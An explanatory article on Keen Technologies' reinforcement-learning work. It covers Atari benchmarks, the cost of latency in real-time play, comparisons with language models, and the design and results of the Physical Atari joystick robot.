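# Keen Technologies' research on reinforcement learning in Atari games and physical robots

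## Why does Keen Technologies study Atari games instead of language models?

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the computer games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can learn any task a person can. Keen is a small research company in Dallas. Most of the AI industry pursues AGI through large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous collections of text. Keen instead works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Keen trains its programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, first in software and more recently through a robot that moves a real joystick.

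### How an agent learns Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each broken brick and loses a life for each missed ball. The learning program, called the agent, isn't given these rules. It receives an observation, the picture on the screen, usually as a stack of the last four frames so that the ball's direction is visible. It then selects an action, one of eighteen combinations of joystick direction and fire button. The game, which is the agent's environment, returns the next picture and a reward, normally the points just scored.

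The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed is its policy. Most Atari agents improve the policy by learning a value estimate, a prediction of the future reward that will follow each possible action. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the usual definition. The agent tries to maximise the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

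where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Q(s, a) stands for the sum that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Correct values have to agree from one moment to the next:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the next situation, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The agent learns by correcting ratings that disagree with what happens next. Suppose a neural network rates a position in Breakout at 5 points, and a moment later the ball slips past the paddle and the best available rating drops to 1. The 5 was too high, so the agent adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give similar positions a slightly lower rating next time. After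 millions of such corrections, the agent tends to keep the paddle under the ball. During training, it usually takes the best-rated action but, with a small probability called epsilon, takes a random one so that it keeps discovering alternatives. This method is called epsilon-greedy exploration.

The standard software for such experiments is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs more than a hundred Atari games and passes pictures, actions and rewards between the game and the agent.

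### The company and its bet

Carmack raised $20 million for Keen in August 2022, according to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022). The investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison and Sequoia Capital. That December, Carmack left Meta, where he had worked on virtual reality. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, joined him in 2023. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, said the pair aimed to produce a genuine AI prototype by 2030. By May 2025 Keen had six researchers, listed in the slides of its *Research Directions* as Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell, Lucas Nestler and Carmack. Sutton left in July 2026 to start his own laboratory, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack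 to start his own AI lab* (2026).

Carmack's first argument for staying away from language models was more about the industry than the technology. In an early-2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he complained of "groupthink" among the large laboratories, which drew on the same pool of researchers and could reproduce one another's products within months. Since nobody knew the route to AGI, he thought somebody ought to search elsewhere, and he offered himself as a "random test point". He thought that perhaps half a dozen important insights were missing and that buying warehouses of processors before finding those insights would waste money. He put the chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, but told investors only that he had a "non-negligible" chance of working out some of the important pieces himself. This modest argument would hold even if language models turned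 out very well, because one company searching elsewhere costs little.

Carmack made the technical argument in a May 2025 talk at Amii's Upper Bound conference. His written version, Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), contrasts two ways of learning. A language model trains on text that has been cut up and shuffled, so each adjustment of its weights draws on a huge mixture of unrelated passages. Carmack calls this the blender, and says it lets a language model "know everything without learning anything". People and animals get a single stream of experience, in order, and their actions change what comes next. Carmack calls the blender's results awe-inspiring, but points out that a language model trained on a library one book at a time would forget each book while reading the next. Animals have to learn under roughly those conditions.

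Keen's first games were for the Sega Master System, a somewhat more sophisticated console than the Atari. Carmack picked it partly to be contrarian, and gave it up because he could not compare his results with the large body of work on Atari. Carmack, a low-level programmer by habit, also began by writing his own C++ code for graphics processors, then moved through ready-made libraries to PyTorch, the common toolkit for neural networks, which made experiments much faster. He says he stayed too long with small experiments on local machines.

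The most ambitious early plan was to have an agent learn from passive video before it played games. It would watch television with a moving centre of attention and learn, for example, that objects still exist when they leave view, which should make games easier to understand later. Carmack imagined an endless wall of programmes and games that the agent would explore out of curiosity. He shelved the plan when he found enough unsolved problems in playing several games.

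### Why Atari, if agents already match human scores?

DeepMind's 2013 Atari agents had impressed Carmack because they played from the picture alone. Computer games had long had "bots" that outplayed people, but those programs read the game's internal data. He remembered predicting that streaming games as video would end most cheating, because he thought nobody could write a program that played using only the picture.

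He now gives three reasons for staying with these games. Commercial designers made them, so no researcher has shaped them, even unconsciously, to favour a particular method. The games also differ a great deal, and when a technique helps in one and hurts in another, that raises a useful question. Finally, researchers can compare new results with a decade of earlier ones. Keen's paper on its robot, *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), also gives this last reason, explaining that the team chose ALE games because researchers already understand how learning algorithms perform on them in simulation.

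Minecraft and Pokémon are the obvious alternatives to Atari games. Carmack agrees that scrolling and three-dimensional games would bring new difficulties, but says the added complexity will not help solve the problems that remain in simple games. Complicated games also tempt researchers to give the agent internal game data, which he considers cheating. Research on testing language models gives his view some support. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) returned to Atari partly because most models make so little progress in elaborate commercial games that their scores barely differ.

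Whether Atari is solved depends on how much practice agents get. Researchers customarily allow 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. With that much experience, agents match or beat the reported human scores on most games, and Carmack has little interest in pushing them higher. He says a graduate student picks up one of these games in about an hour, though he grants that a month would be rather impressive for something like a newborn opening its eyes for the first time.

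Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. The usual test is Atari 100k, which gives the agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or one hour and 51 minutes of play. The older allowance was 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

Carmack's reference point is BBF, an agent that Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). BBF has a far larger network than earlier agents of its kind and reuses its experience heavily. At full strength, it updates its network eight times per step using past play stored in a replay buffer, whereas DQN, DeepMind's best-known Atari agent, updates once every four steps. BBF also learns to predict its own future internal representations and periodically resets part of its network. Carmack takes the benefit of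 these resets as a sign that something is fundamentally wrong with how such networks learn.

BBF beat the human reference score on 12 of the 26 games. EfficientZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, beat it on 14. Single games show how uneven such results are. Researchers usually convert scores to a scale on which random play is 0 and the human reference is 1:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

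In Breakout, BBF scored 370.6, the human 30.5 and random play 1.7. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 1, BBF's score is 12.8. Its score in Alien, a maze game, is 0.14 on the same scale, so an average of the two is a poor measure of its performance in either game.

Progress since then has been steady but has taken a fairly large amount of computing time. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still credited the best Atari 100k results to EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that searches through possible futures before every move. Two months later, *DyMoDreamer* reported a mean of 157% of human performance and a median of 71%, so the agent scored at or below 71% of the human level on half the games. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF-sized networks and averaged their value estimates. With both systems making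 a quarter of BBF's full number of updates per step, the mean score of the middle half of all runs was 0.96 for the combination and 0.84 for BBF. The combination did better than BBF on 15 of 26 games and needed about eight times the computing time. Widening a single BBF network to about the same total size lowered its score to 0.72.

### What the scores leave out

Carmack distrusts many of these numbers, partly because scores vary between runs. The same agent can score very differently when it starts from different random weights, and most papers average only about five runs per game. The paper *NASDAQ* (2026) lists an older agent, SPR, at 180 points in Bank Heist, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432. The BBF paper lists SPR at 345 in the same game. Differences that large can exceed the improvement a new method is supposed to show. Long games make the problem worse. A full game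 of Pitfall! lasts 20 minutes, or 72,000 frames, so a budget of 400,000 frames allows only five full games.

The score also depends on when the researcher measures it. During training, the agent is still improving and making random exploratory moves, so a smoothed training curve understates what it can do at the end. Many papers therefore stop the learning and score the agent on a separate set of games; *DyMoDreamer* used 100 games per title. That paper also shows how knowledge of a particular game can influence the settings. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a road, which random moves almost never achieve. *DyMoDreamer* cut the randomness of the agent's choices ten-thousandfold for that one game.

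Another complaint is that the emulator is deterministic by default, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. An agent can then do well by finding a good sequence and repeating it, and Carmack notes that an agent can learn in this setting even if it sees only its own past actions and not the screen. A memorised sequence is useless if the game varies slightly. The usual remedy is sticky actions, where the emulator occasionally ignores the new action and repeats the previous one. Atari 100k does not use them, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) still followed that convention in August 2026. Atari 100k results therefore cannot rule out that BBF or its successors memorise sequences, though this does not prove that they do.

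The human baseline is also low. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduces the reference scores for all 26 games. They come from a professional player, but *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the result of about two hours of play. It also notes that some agents average more than 10,000% of this baseline but remain far behind human world records.

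None of this undermines Carmack's choice of games. His complaints are about the test conditions, and Keen can change those.

### Could a language model learn the games instead?

Carmack himself raised the more serious objection. In his 2025 notes, he admits he is wary that models built like today's language models might absorb traditional reinforcement learning. He asks whether such a model could be told to learn, carefully, to do well in an environment absent from its training data. "Even if grotesquely inefficient, that would be an important Bitter Lesson," he wrote. He was alluding to the 2019 essay in which Sutton argues that general methods using more computation keep beating methods built on human insight.

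ARC-AGI-3 is close to the experiment he described. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of small original games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a good human playing for the first time. The foundation squares this ratio, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level. In March 2026 the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. This was far below human performance, though under such a harsh formula it doesn't mean they failed at everything.

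This changed about six months later. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, using fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

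The adapted setup, unlike the other, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The model's weights are the same in both setups and do not change during play, so whatever it learns about a new game is stored in that running record. With a better record, it plays almost perfectly. For games of this kind, the answer to Carmack's question is therefore fairly clearly yes, and the model needs few actions. Some of the rise since March may come from training on similar puzzles, which the foundation believes happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Even so, the results show that language models are not helpless in an unfamiliar interactive world.

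The result is limited in scope. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person about 20 minutes at most, so the record stays short. Without that record, the model would start the same game again with no memory of it. The benchmark never has a model spend weeks on other games and then return to the first. Also, nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so the player can think between moves without penalty. The foundation chose this design because it wanted to test reasoning, not perception or reflexes.

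Language models have done much worse on Atari itself. Fu and colleagues tested models that also accept images on 20 Atari games, in runs of 30 seconds of game time, with instructions for each game in the prompt and sticky actions off. They could find ready-trained RL agents for 16 of the games, and those agents came first in 14. The models had particular trouble with motion. For instance, they correctly answered between 47% and 74% of questions about whether an object in a series of frames was moving left or right. Giving a model the full history of its play usually didn't help. In Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on 49% of its turns in the second half of its runs when it had the full history, compared with under 1% when it had only a few clips selected by the researchers.

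This is weaker evidence for Keen's approach than it looks. The RL agents had trained on the same games, while the language models had half a minute, which is hardly a test of learning. The language models also dated from early 2026. They included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had all scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, so their Atari results are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

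The researchers also paused each game while the model generated its reply. In the shooting game Assault, an enemy projectile hits the player about two tenths of a second after it appears. Without the pause, a model that needed one second to reply would lose a life before making its first move.

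## What changes when the game does not wait for the agent?

The standard Atari software pauses for every agent, not only for slow language models. Usually, the learning program sends an action to the emulator, which runs the game forward four frames, returns the new picture and reward, and stops. The agent then chooses its next action and may update its network. Whether this takes a millisecond or an hour, the ball in Breakout stays where it was, and the new action takes effect on the next frame.

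According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Carmack thinks AI research has become too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations, where the game waits for the agent. He compares this to a board game. In his setup, the game instead runs on its own clock at 60 frames a second. When a new picture is ready, the program calls the agent, passes it the picture and applies whatever action comes back. While the agent is choosing an action, the joystick stays where it was and the ball keeps moving, so an agent that takes too long misses pictures. The same arrangement works for an emulator and for a camera pointed at a real screen.

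In each cycle on Keen's robot, Javed and colleagues have the agent look at the newest picture, send an action immediately, and then learn in the time left before the next picture. Learning first would delay the action. They took this order from *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), by Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, including Sutton. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was known before Keen's work. Ramstedt and Pal's *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave it a mathematical form in which the agent has exactly one time step to compute each action. An action selected now takes effect one step later, so Ramstedt and Pal describe the agent's situation as a pair (s, a), where s is the state of the game and a is the action about to take effect.

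### Speed and latency

A game that keeps running creates two difficulties. The first is that the agent's computing speed limits how often it can act. Carmack writes in his notes for Keen Technologies that reasonable versions of the classic algorithms manage about 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, or one every four frames, while some sample-efficient systems are too slow by orders of magnitude.

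Published timings support the direction of his claim, but not always the size of the gap. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) trained versions of EfficientZero for 130,000 decisions, which took about 20 hours on two consumer graphics cards. At 15 decisions a second, that much play lasts 2.4 hours, so the system was about eight times too slow. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that simulates possible continuations before each move in games such as Pac-Man. With 32 simulations per move, the planner made about nine moves a second on an H100, an expensive data-centre processor.

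Latency is the delay between an event on the screen and the effect of the agent's response. Carmack suggests trying an online reaction-time test, where people average more than 160 milliseconds, and Keen's robot responds about as quickly. A delay of 160 milliseconds lasts about 10 frames at 60 frames a second, or between two and three decisions at 15 decisions a second. The ball therefore travels for about 10 frames between the image that prompts a joystick press and the paddle's movement.

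More computing power can let an agent act more often without removing the delay between seeing and acting. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network like an assembly line, with each layer starting on the next picture as soon as it finished the last. This produces more actions per second, but if each of N layers takes time δ, every action still depends on a picture that is Nδ old. The researchers added shortcuts that carry the newest picture to the output quickly, giving a rough response that the deeper layers refine. With the best shortcuts, the agents reached 79% of the undelayed score on simulated walking and running bodies, but only 52% on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

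### Why prediction can make delay worse

Carmack reports that the classic value-learning agents degrade fairly gradually as latency rises, though faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. The decline is gradual because the value estimate for pressing left covers the reward over the next several seconds and does not require the paddle to move at once. If pressing left when the ball is at a certain height tends to lead to the paddle returning the ball, the estimate for that press goes up. With a longer delay, the agent can learn to press earlier.

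The picture doesn't show which actions the agent has chosen but have yet to take effect. If a press to the right is pending, the paddle will have moved by the time the next press takes effect. The pending actions also change as the policy improves, so the same action on the same picture starts to produce different results. Anokin and colleagues show mathematically that including recent actions in the agent's input removes this source of instability. Keen's robot agent receives a running summary of its recent actions for the same purpose.

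Many sample-efficient agents also learn to predict what will follow from the current picture and the latest action. If actions take effect late, an agent that pressed right two decisions ago and presses left now may see the paddle move right in the next picture. From enough such examples, the agent learns that the latest action has the wrong effect, or hardly any, and a plan built on those predictions is useless. The slides from Keen Technologies include world models, which simulate the game internally, and SPR in this group. BBF makes the same kind of prediction as SPR. *StarWM* (2026) isolates part of the problem with a network that learned to link each pair of adjacent pictures to the latest action. When the researchers delayed the effects of actions, the network's internal representation held less information about the shapes and sizes of objects. Comparing pictures across the correct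 interval restored that information.

Researchers can test for this weakness in an ordinary emulator by putting each new action at the back of a short queue and having the emulator perform the one at the front. With a queue of two, the action the agent selects at its eighth decision takes effect at the tenth. Carmack says this needs only a couple of lines of code and encourages everyone to try it.

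An easy repair is to build the same queue into the agent, so that it pairs each picture with the action from two decisions earlier. Carmack expects this to recover much of the lost performance, but says it does so without solving the underlying problem. The programmer has measured the delay and written it into the agent, which still assumes that actions take effect on a fixed schedule. On a robot the delay varies, because the motors take longer to make some movements than others.

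### How much delay costs in practice

Valensi and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 15 Atari games with delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps. In Qbert, at a constant delay of five steps, the ordinary version scored 323, while a version given the length of the delay scored 13,086. The second version used its learned model to predict the game state after the pending actions, then planned from there. These results support Carmack's claims that predictive agents can fail badly under delay and that a correction matched to the delay can prevent this. The test was harsher than his, since five steps of four frames last a third of a second. At 25 steps, however, even the corrected version scored only 622 in Qbert.

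Whether his claim about simpler agents holds depends more on the game. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, tested a value-learning agent that did not account for the delay. In Name This Game, its score fell from 2,153 with a five-step delay to 1,775 with a 25-step delay. In the racing game Enduro, it fell from 33 with a five-step delay to 0.5 with a 15-step delay.

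Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, offer an explanation for such differences. They divide an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with perfect play, into three parts:

total regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

Regret from inaction comes from frames in which the agent supplies no action. The researchers could remove it by running several copies of a slow network with staggered starts, so that one copy always had an action ready. Regret from delay remains, and in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

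1 − pᵏ

where k is the number of steps that pass while the agent computes, and p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the game's least predictable situation. If the game is fully predictable, p is 1 and the expression is zero. If p is 0.95 and k is 10, it is already about 0.40.

Their experiments fit this account. They ran Atari games at 60 frames a second in simulated real time and trained DQN agents with networks of different sizes. In Krull, which is predictable, agents beat the human score despite considerable delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically, agents struggled to stay at the human level as their networks became larger and slower.

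None of these studies compares a simple agent with a predictive one when both are unaware of a delay of around 160 milliseconds. Carmack's ranking of the two is therefore based mostly on his own experience, for which he gives no figures.

His objection to a hard-coded delay has better evidence behind it. In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a planning agent to control a simulated two-legged walker under different delays, then tested each version without further learning. The scores below are averages over five trained agents.

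| Delay during training | Test: none | Test: 1 step | Test: 2 steps | Test: 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 |
| Always 2 steps | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 |
| Varying | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 |

Training the agent at a fixed delay of two steps helped at that delay but made it perform very badly with no delay. Training with varying delays worked much better than the fixed delay when the test delay was shorter than two steps, and better even at two steps, though not at three. It still did not make the agent robust, because when the delay fluctuated during the test, the agent scored 313, hardly more than the 290 of the agent trained without any delay. The task was walking rather than playing Atari games, but the agent showed the same weakness that Carmack describes.

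### How often should an agent act?

Carmack found that agents learn worse at 60 decisions a second, although he agrees that acting on every frame, which could reduce latency, benefits games like Breakout. He attributes the worse learning to a small action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Holding the joystick the wrong way for a sixtieth of a second barely moves the paddle, and the next decision can correct it, so the two values are almost equal. Suppose the gap is 0.4 points at 15 decisions a second and 0.1 at 60. A network whose estimates are typically off by 0.2 will usually rank the actions correctly at the slower rate, but often get them wrong at the faster one.

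Changing the discount γ does not solve this. An agent that uses γ = 0.99 at 15 decisions a second needs about 0.9975 at 60 to give the same weight to a reward one second away. Carmack made this sort of adjustment and still saw worse learning. He suspects that agents need actions of variable length, so they can commit to a long movement and still react quickly when necessary. For now, Keen's robot takes 30 pictures a second and selects a new action after every other picture, which brings it back to 15 decisions a second.

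The decision rate also determines how often an epsilon-greedy agent acts randomly. At 15 decisions a second, an epsilon of 0.1 produces 1.5 random actions every second, and an epsilon of 0.01 produces one about every seven seconds. Carmack reports much worse scores with the higher setting. In Breakout, moving the wrong way for four frames can be enough to miss a fast ball. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and spends about half the time at its edge, where a random move can make it fall off and lose a life.

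Setting epsilon to zero is also risky, because some games start only when the player presses the fire button, and an agent that wrongly rates that button low can wait forever. Keen's robot uses a fixed epsilon of 1/64, or roughly one random action every four seconds. Carmack doubts that picking at random from all the actions can be right. One alternative he mentions is to select actions with probabilities that depend on their ratings, so that the agent often tries an action that looks nearly as good as the best and rarely tries one that looks disastrous.

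### One game or many copies?

Researchers often speed up training by running many copies of a game at once, which also means each update of the network draws on many different moments of play. A single game supplies long runs of nearly identical pictures, so learning from the latest ones pulls the whole network towards whatever is happening now. Carmack's slides call parallel environments "a crutch". He argues that people and animals learn from one stream of experience, so an algorithm that fails with one stream has a defect that parallel copies hide.

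The comparison with animals is not entirely fair, since evolution has prepared their brains and Keen's networks start from random weights. Keen's robot agent also gets some of the same variety from a replay buffer. Each update uses 16 moments of play, the four most recent and 12 older ones. Still, the practical argument is strong, because a robot has only one body and cannot run many sessions at once.

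A more serious objection is that insisting on real time may exclude the methods most likely to work. If better learning needs more computation than fits between two frames, it makes sense to find a slow method first and speed it up later. Carmack says agents should still learn much faster from larger batches of parallel games, and that this will matter for training an AGI. He also thinks human-level play on the robot looks feasible, especially if it can use a large remote GPU. That would speed up the computation, but sending pictures and actions over a network would add latency.

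Recent work also suggests that agents can use slow computation in real time. Riemer and colleagues played Tetris with networks of up to a billion parameters by running staggered copies, although this needed many processors. Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network to choose when their planner should run for longer. While the planner runs, a policy that needs about two milliseconds per decision keeps playing. This combination beat fixed planning times in all five of their games, and it still worked when the game and the agent ran on separate GPUs.

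The objection also applies only to speed. A researcher with a very slow algorithm can keep using an emulator that waits for the agent, add a queue that delays the agent's actions, and test whether the algorithm copes with latency before making it faster.

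## How does the Atari-playing robot work, and what has it learned?

A delay queue reproduces one difficulty of the physical world in an emulator. Carmack wanted to find the others, so his team pointed a camera at a game screen and had a robot work the joystick. Keen showed a first version at the Upper Bound conference in May 2025. The company then developed a sturdier system, Physical Atari, which Javed and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026.

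### The 2025 demonstration

The first version used an Atari 2600+, a modern console that plays the old games through an emulator. A gaming laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip ran the agent, which made 15 decisions a second and trained as it played. The laptop could send actions either through wires to the joystick port or through the Robotroller, a robot that Javed designed. The Robotroller moves a real joystick with three servos, which are small motors that turn to a commanded position.

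Carmack's notes for Keen Technologies list eight games: Ms. Pac-Man, Centipede, Qbert, Defender, Krull, Atlantis, Up 'n Down and Battlezone. The team chose only games that restart when the player presses fire, because many others need someone to pull the console's reset switch after each game. It also dropped some games because the score was not always visible. Yars' Revenge hides it most of the time, and Berzerk moves it around and shows other things in its place.

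The agent needed the score because its reward came from changes in it. An emulator can take the score from the game's memory, but the robot has to read the digits on the screen through a camera. Carmack found this the trickiest part of the project, even though recognising digits is one of the oldest successes of neural networks. The games display their scores differently, so the team wrote several score readers with rules for particular games, and still worried that they would malfunction in public. If a reader mistakes a 3 for an 8, the agent receives a reward it didn't earn and learns from it.

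The slides from Keen Technologies call the project "kind of a stunt" and report decent learning within a few hours, but give no scores. They also describe a problem that an emulator would not have revealed. When the joystick moves from one position to another, it can pass through positions that the agent did not choose. In Atlantis, where the joystick's direction determines which gun fires, this can fire the wrong one. Carmack concluded that an agent in this situation should receive its own recent actions as input.

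### From the screen to the joystick and back

The 2026 platform solves the score problem by replacing the console with the Atari Devbox, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) with a five-inch screen. The Devbox runs the Arcade Learning Environment at 60 frames a second, so it has the exact reward and can display it in a form that a camera reads easily. It draws AprilTags, square black-and-white markers similar to QR codes, around the game picture. Four of them mark the corners of the screen. A fifth shows whether the latest reward is 0, 1 or −1, and a sixth changes each time a new non-zero reward arrives, so the agent can count two quick rewards separately.

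An ordinary webcam with fixed focus and exposure sends 30 uncompressed pictures a second to a desktop computer. Software finds the corner tags, cuts out and straightens the game picture, and reads the reward. After every second picture, the agent selects one of the eighteen actions. The Robotroller then turns its servos to the preset positions for that action. One servo moves the stick left and right, one moves it up and down, and one presses the button. The movements are about 7 to 12 degrees from the centre. Just before each new frame, the Devbox checks the five wires of the unmodified joystick, as it would if a person were playing.

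To measure the delay in this loop, Javed and colleagues displayed a marker for one action and started a timer. The robot recognised the marker and moved the stick, and the timer stopped when the right signal appeared on the joystick's wires. They averaged 30 trials for each movement. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, but the fastest took 123, so a single fixed correction for the delay would be wrong by up to two and a half game frames for some movements. The measurement excludes the time a neural network needs to select an action, so the delay in real play is longer.

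Javed and colleagues say that Physical Atari, which they define as the whole system including the camera and computer, costs less than $1,000 to build. They itemize only the Robotroller's purchased components, at about $400. That would leave about $600 for the Devbox, the camera and a computer, which is very little given that the team used a powerful Framework desktop. The figure is probably best read as the cost of adding the robot to a computer the laboratory already owns. The laboratory also needs a consumer 3D printer, which takes around 12 hours to make the rest of the Robotroller's parts.

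### How the team stopped the robot from breaking

In 2025 the servos and joysticks kept wearing out, because an agent that learns by trial and error moves the stick hundreds of thousands of times, often pointlessly. The team put all the moving parts on ball bearings and lined up the two arms so that their axes meet at the joystick's pivot. When screws worked loose, the team secured them with thread-locking glue. The plastic gears inside the servos wore down, so the team bought a more expensive model with metal gears. In one build, the plastic piece that connects a servo to the arm snapped, and the team replaced it with a metal one.

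After these repairs the robot lasted, but the joystick wore out. This was surprising, since people use the same joystick for years. Javed and colleagues traced the wear to the way the servos moved. A servo decides how hard to push with a rule of this kind:

push = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

The error is the distance between the arm's position and its target. The manufacturer sets P high and I and D to zero, so the arm jerks towards each new target. The team lowered P, added a little D to damp the movement, and used a large I so that the push builds up smoothly.

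The large I caused a new fault. If something held the stick back, the accumulated error kept growing, and the current could rise until the servo locked up and someone had to restart it by hand. To prevent this, the team added a "high-current reflex", a program that continually checks the current. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the program sets the servo's target to its present position and cuts the torque for one millisecond. Javed and colleagues compare this to the reflex that protects human tendons from too much tension. They suggest that similar reflexes would let learning agents explore on other robots without damaging them.

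With these changes, the team ran Robotrollers for weeks on the same joystick without significant wear. In the journal version of the paper, the team thanks two people for finding the weak spot in a part that "repeatedly broke", so a laboratory that builds a copy should still expect some repairs.

### How the agent learns

The agent belongs to the same family as DQN, with changes that suit a camera and a slow joystick. It shrinks each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and blends it into a running average of earlier ones. A moving ball then leaves a fading trail that shows its direction, which most Atari agents get from a stack of four frames. Blending also reduces camera noise.

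The agent keeps a similar running average of its recent actions. It describes each action with separate codes for vertical movement, horizontal movement and the fire button, so "up" and "up-right" share most of their description, and what the agent learns about one can help with the other. Keen's network takes the picture and the actions together and produces a single rating, whereas DQN takes a picture and produces a separate rating for every action. Keen's agent can compare actions by feeding each candidate into the network.

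To correct its ratings, the agent uses a 12-step return, which adds up the rewards from the next 12 pictures and then relies on an estimate for everything after that:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹²Q₁₂

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards that arrive with the next 12 pictures, and γ, the discount, is 0.99. Q₁₂ is the estimate, made at the twelfth picture, of the discounted reward still to come. G is what the agent's original rating should have been. Suppose the agent scores a point on the fifth picture and Q₁₂ is 2. Then G is 0.99⁴ + 0.99¹² × 2, or about 2.73, so an original rating of 2 would have been too low.

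Twelve pictures span 0.4 seconds, more than twice the measured response time, so the sum usually includes the first effects of the action. A one-step return would cover only a thirtieth of a second, ending before the joystick had moved. With this discount, a reward ten seconds away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one.

Q₁₂ comes from a target network, a copy of the main network that the program refreshes every 32 pictures, or about once a second. Without this copy, every correction would also shift the values that the agent is trained to match.

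The agent updates its network after every fourth picture, using 16 moments from its stored experience. Four of them are always the newest, so the agent learns from every moment at least once soon after it happens. If it drew all 16 at random from the 108,000 pictures in an hour of play, it would usually miss the newest ones. Sutton and Modayil, two of the paper's five authors, would prefer an agent with no stored experience, but this one depends on it.

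The agent makes one update for every two decisions, while BBF in its full configuration makes 16. This difference helps explain how Keen's agent can learn in real time on a desktop computer.

### Six games, then a different robot

In the first experiment, the agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, starting from scratch each time and using the same settings for all six. The team ran each game four or five times, for about five and a half hours per run. The agent improved in every game, with similar results from run to run. The runs totaled around 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

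This is good evidence that the hardware works and that an existing type of algorithm can learn through it. It is much weaker evidence about how well the agent plays, because Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step over the agent's whole life, including its clumsy first minutes. In Pong, where each point won is worth 1 and each point lost −1, this average stayed below zero, so the agent lost more points than it won over the whole run, though it may have been winning by the end.

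The reward markers also leave out how many points the agent scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth at least 200 points and eating a dot is worth 10, but both give the agent a reward of 1. Researchers have often simplified Atari rewards like this during training so that the same settings work across games, but they normally report the real game score afterwards. Javed and colleagues do not. They also don't have a person play on the same small screen for comparison, or report how the same agent does in an ordinary emulator. Carmack's 2025 remark that human-level play looks feasible therefore remains untested. Even with real scores, a comparison with BBF would have to account for the agent's number of decisions per run, which was about 300,000, three times the Atari 100k limit.

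For the second experiment, the team trained agents on the same six games for six hours and saved their policies. The team then tested each policy on the Robotroller and joystick used in its training, and on another pair built to the same design. All six policies did worse on the second pair, especially in games that need exact timing. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

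This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it is used in. The result is striking because the difference was small, with the same screen, rules and robot design. However, the team compared only two robots, and the second may have been harder to play with. Training new policies on the second robot and testing them on the first would settle this. The joystick also changed along with the robot, so the experiment cannot show which caused the misses.

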